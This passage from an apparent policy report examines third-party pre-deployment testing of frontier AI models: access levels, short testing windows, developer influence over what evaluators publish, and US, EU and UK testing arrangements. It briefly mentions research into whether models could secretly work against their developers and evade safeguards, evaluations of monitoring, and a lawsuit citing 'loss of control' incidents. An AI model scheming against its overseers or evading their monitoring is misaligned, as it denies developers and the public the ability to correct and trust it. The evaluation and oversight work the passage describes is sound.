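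| AL3 | The model's internal activity, and full control over fine-tuning | Full internal reports, transcripts and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Evaluators with deeper access to a model can find abilities they would miss by only asking it questions. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer 1% of the time, an evaluator who asks 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it. If the answer is short and fixed, an evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate its likelihood directly. This helps much less with a long hacking task, where a model can succeed in many different ways.

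Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for developers today. The main risk is a leak, because token probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator's fine-tuning data could help an attacker get past its safeguards. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators temporary accounts that log their activity.

Evaluators have usually had less time than any of the three levels requires. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* gives several examples. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026, and AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch in September 2025. SecureBio had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, 16 of them weekdays.

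With three weeks of access or less, evaluators can run existing tests but usually can't build new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. If they have longer, the developer may keep changing the model during testing, and the version it releases may differ from the one they tested.

Evaluators often have to take the developer's word for what they can't check themselves. In one case, OpenAI only assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. That assurance can't show whether OpenAI's own tests were any good.

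OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 give four outside organisations much more information. According to ITPro, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and study models during training, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring. None of these projects is mainly meant to check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The agreements might have helped with a decision like the one on GPT-6.1, but would have done less to check Astra's cyber classification.

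The developer also has some influence over what evaluators publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes terms under which evaluators could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their reports. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access and tokens (METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*). Even an unpaid evaluator may hesitate to offend a company that can deny it access in the future.

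The incidents of summer 2026 could make it harder for third-party evaluators to get access. In August, OpenAI announced a review of its third-party cyber testing, including how it handles requests for internet access and for weaker safeguards. Stricter isolation is sensible after the break-in at Hugging Face, but evaluators still need model versions with weaker safeguards.

### Laws and government arrangements

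By December 2026, developers faced a mixture of binding duties and voluntary arrangements, and few of them dealt with the tests themselves.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed terms. Signing is voluntary, but the code is one way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding and requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, and the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. It doesn't specify what "appropriate" access to a model means, and Charnock and colleagues proposed their access levels partly to fill that gap. They read AL1 as the minimum under the code, but acknowledge that others could read the code differently.

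American state laws focus on disclosure. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to use outside evaluators or reach a particular score. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. States can also sue after something has gone wrong, as California did in November when it sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

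At the federal level, testing is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework for testing the hacking abilities of frontier models, and the White House finished it by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had not published the framework. After the organisation Protect Democracy requested the records and sued for them, the government released 132 pages that revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests the government runs or what results would worry it.

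The White House also stopped CAISSI, then called CAISI, from publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing while the government carried out the executive order. The report relied on unnamed sources, but later coverage supports it. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still tests models, so the halt mainly affects people outside government who used its findings to check developers' claims.

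In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior American official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a reasonable aim, but if governments test in turn, the second has less time before release. The administration withdrew the request in October.

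The duty to report incidents is also unclear. On 9 October, President Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The task force called this a national security duty, but nobody had specified how the government would check compliance or punish violations, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Eight days later, its head, Jay Clayton, was still describing mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force's recommendations are due by 1 February 2027.

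Leading developers have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, and that its agreements with the four evaluators support this commitment. AP notes that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor what companies do.

### Voluntary or mandatory testing

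Supporters of voluntary testing worry mainly about delay. Hindustan Times reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and innovation, whoever ran it. Industry groups made a similar complaint in January 2024, when the Biden administration used a 1950 defence law to require some developers to report safety test results before release (Axios, *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order behind that requirement a year later.

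Britain's experience somewhat supports the voluntary approach. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* finds that it has more influence than CAISI, its American counterpart. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none from CAISI. Funding may explain much of the difference. According to AP, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

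Critics reply that companies can end voluntary access whenever they want. AP notes that AI companies can limit what independent evaluators see, or stop using them, and contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets standards. The comparison is fair when it comes to independence, but a crash test stays useful for years, whereas models solved AISI's hardest cyber range the first time the institute used it. A law that named particular tests would soon be out of date, and developers would have a strong incentive to train their models to pass those tests.

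Legal power doesn't guarantee that a government will act on the evidence, either. In 2026, the American government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but that its results had little influence on the decision, which competing advisers and business leaders shaped. Nothing required the government to base its decision on test results or explain it publicly.

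National rules also do not cover developers in other countries. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for a global agreement on AI and plans to make it the top agenda item when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. President Trump has dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

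Requiring developers to give evaluators access is easier to defend than requiring models to meet a pass mark. Governments could require developers to give qualified evaluators the necessary versions of a model and enough time to test them, and to let them publish their conclusions with only dangerous details removed. The tests could then change as models improve, and a company couldn't end the testing because it disliked the result. The delay need not be long. Giving SecureBio 20 business days with GPT-6.2 Astra before launch, as the EU code suggests for most evaluations, would have added four business days.
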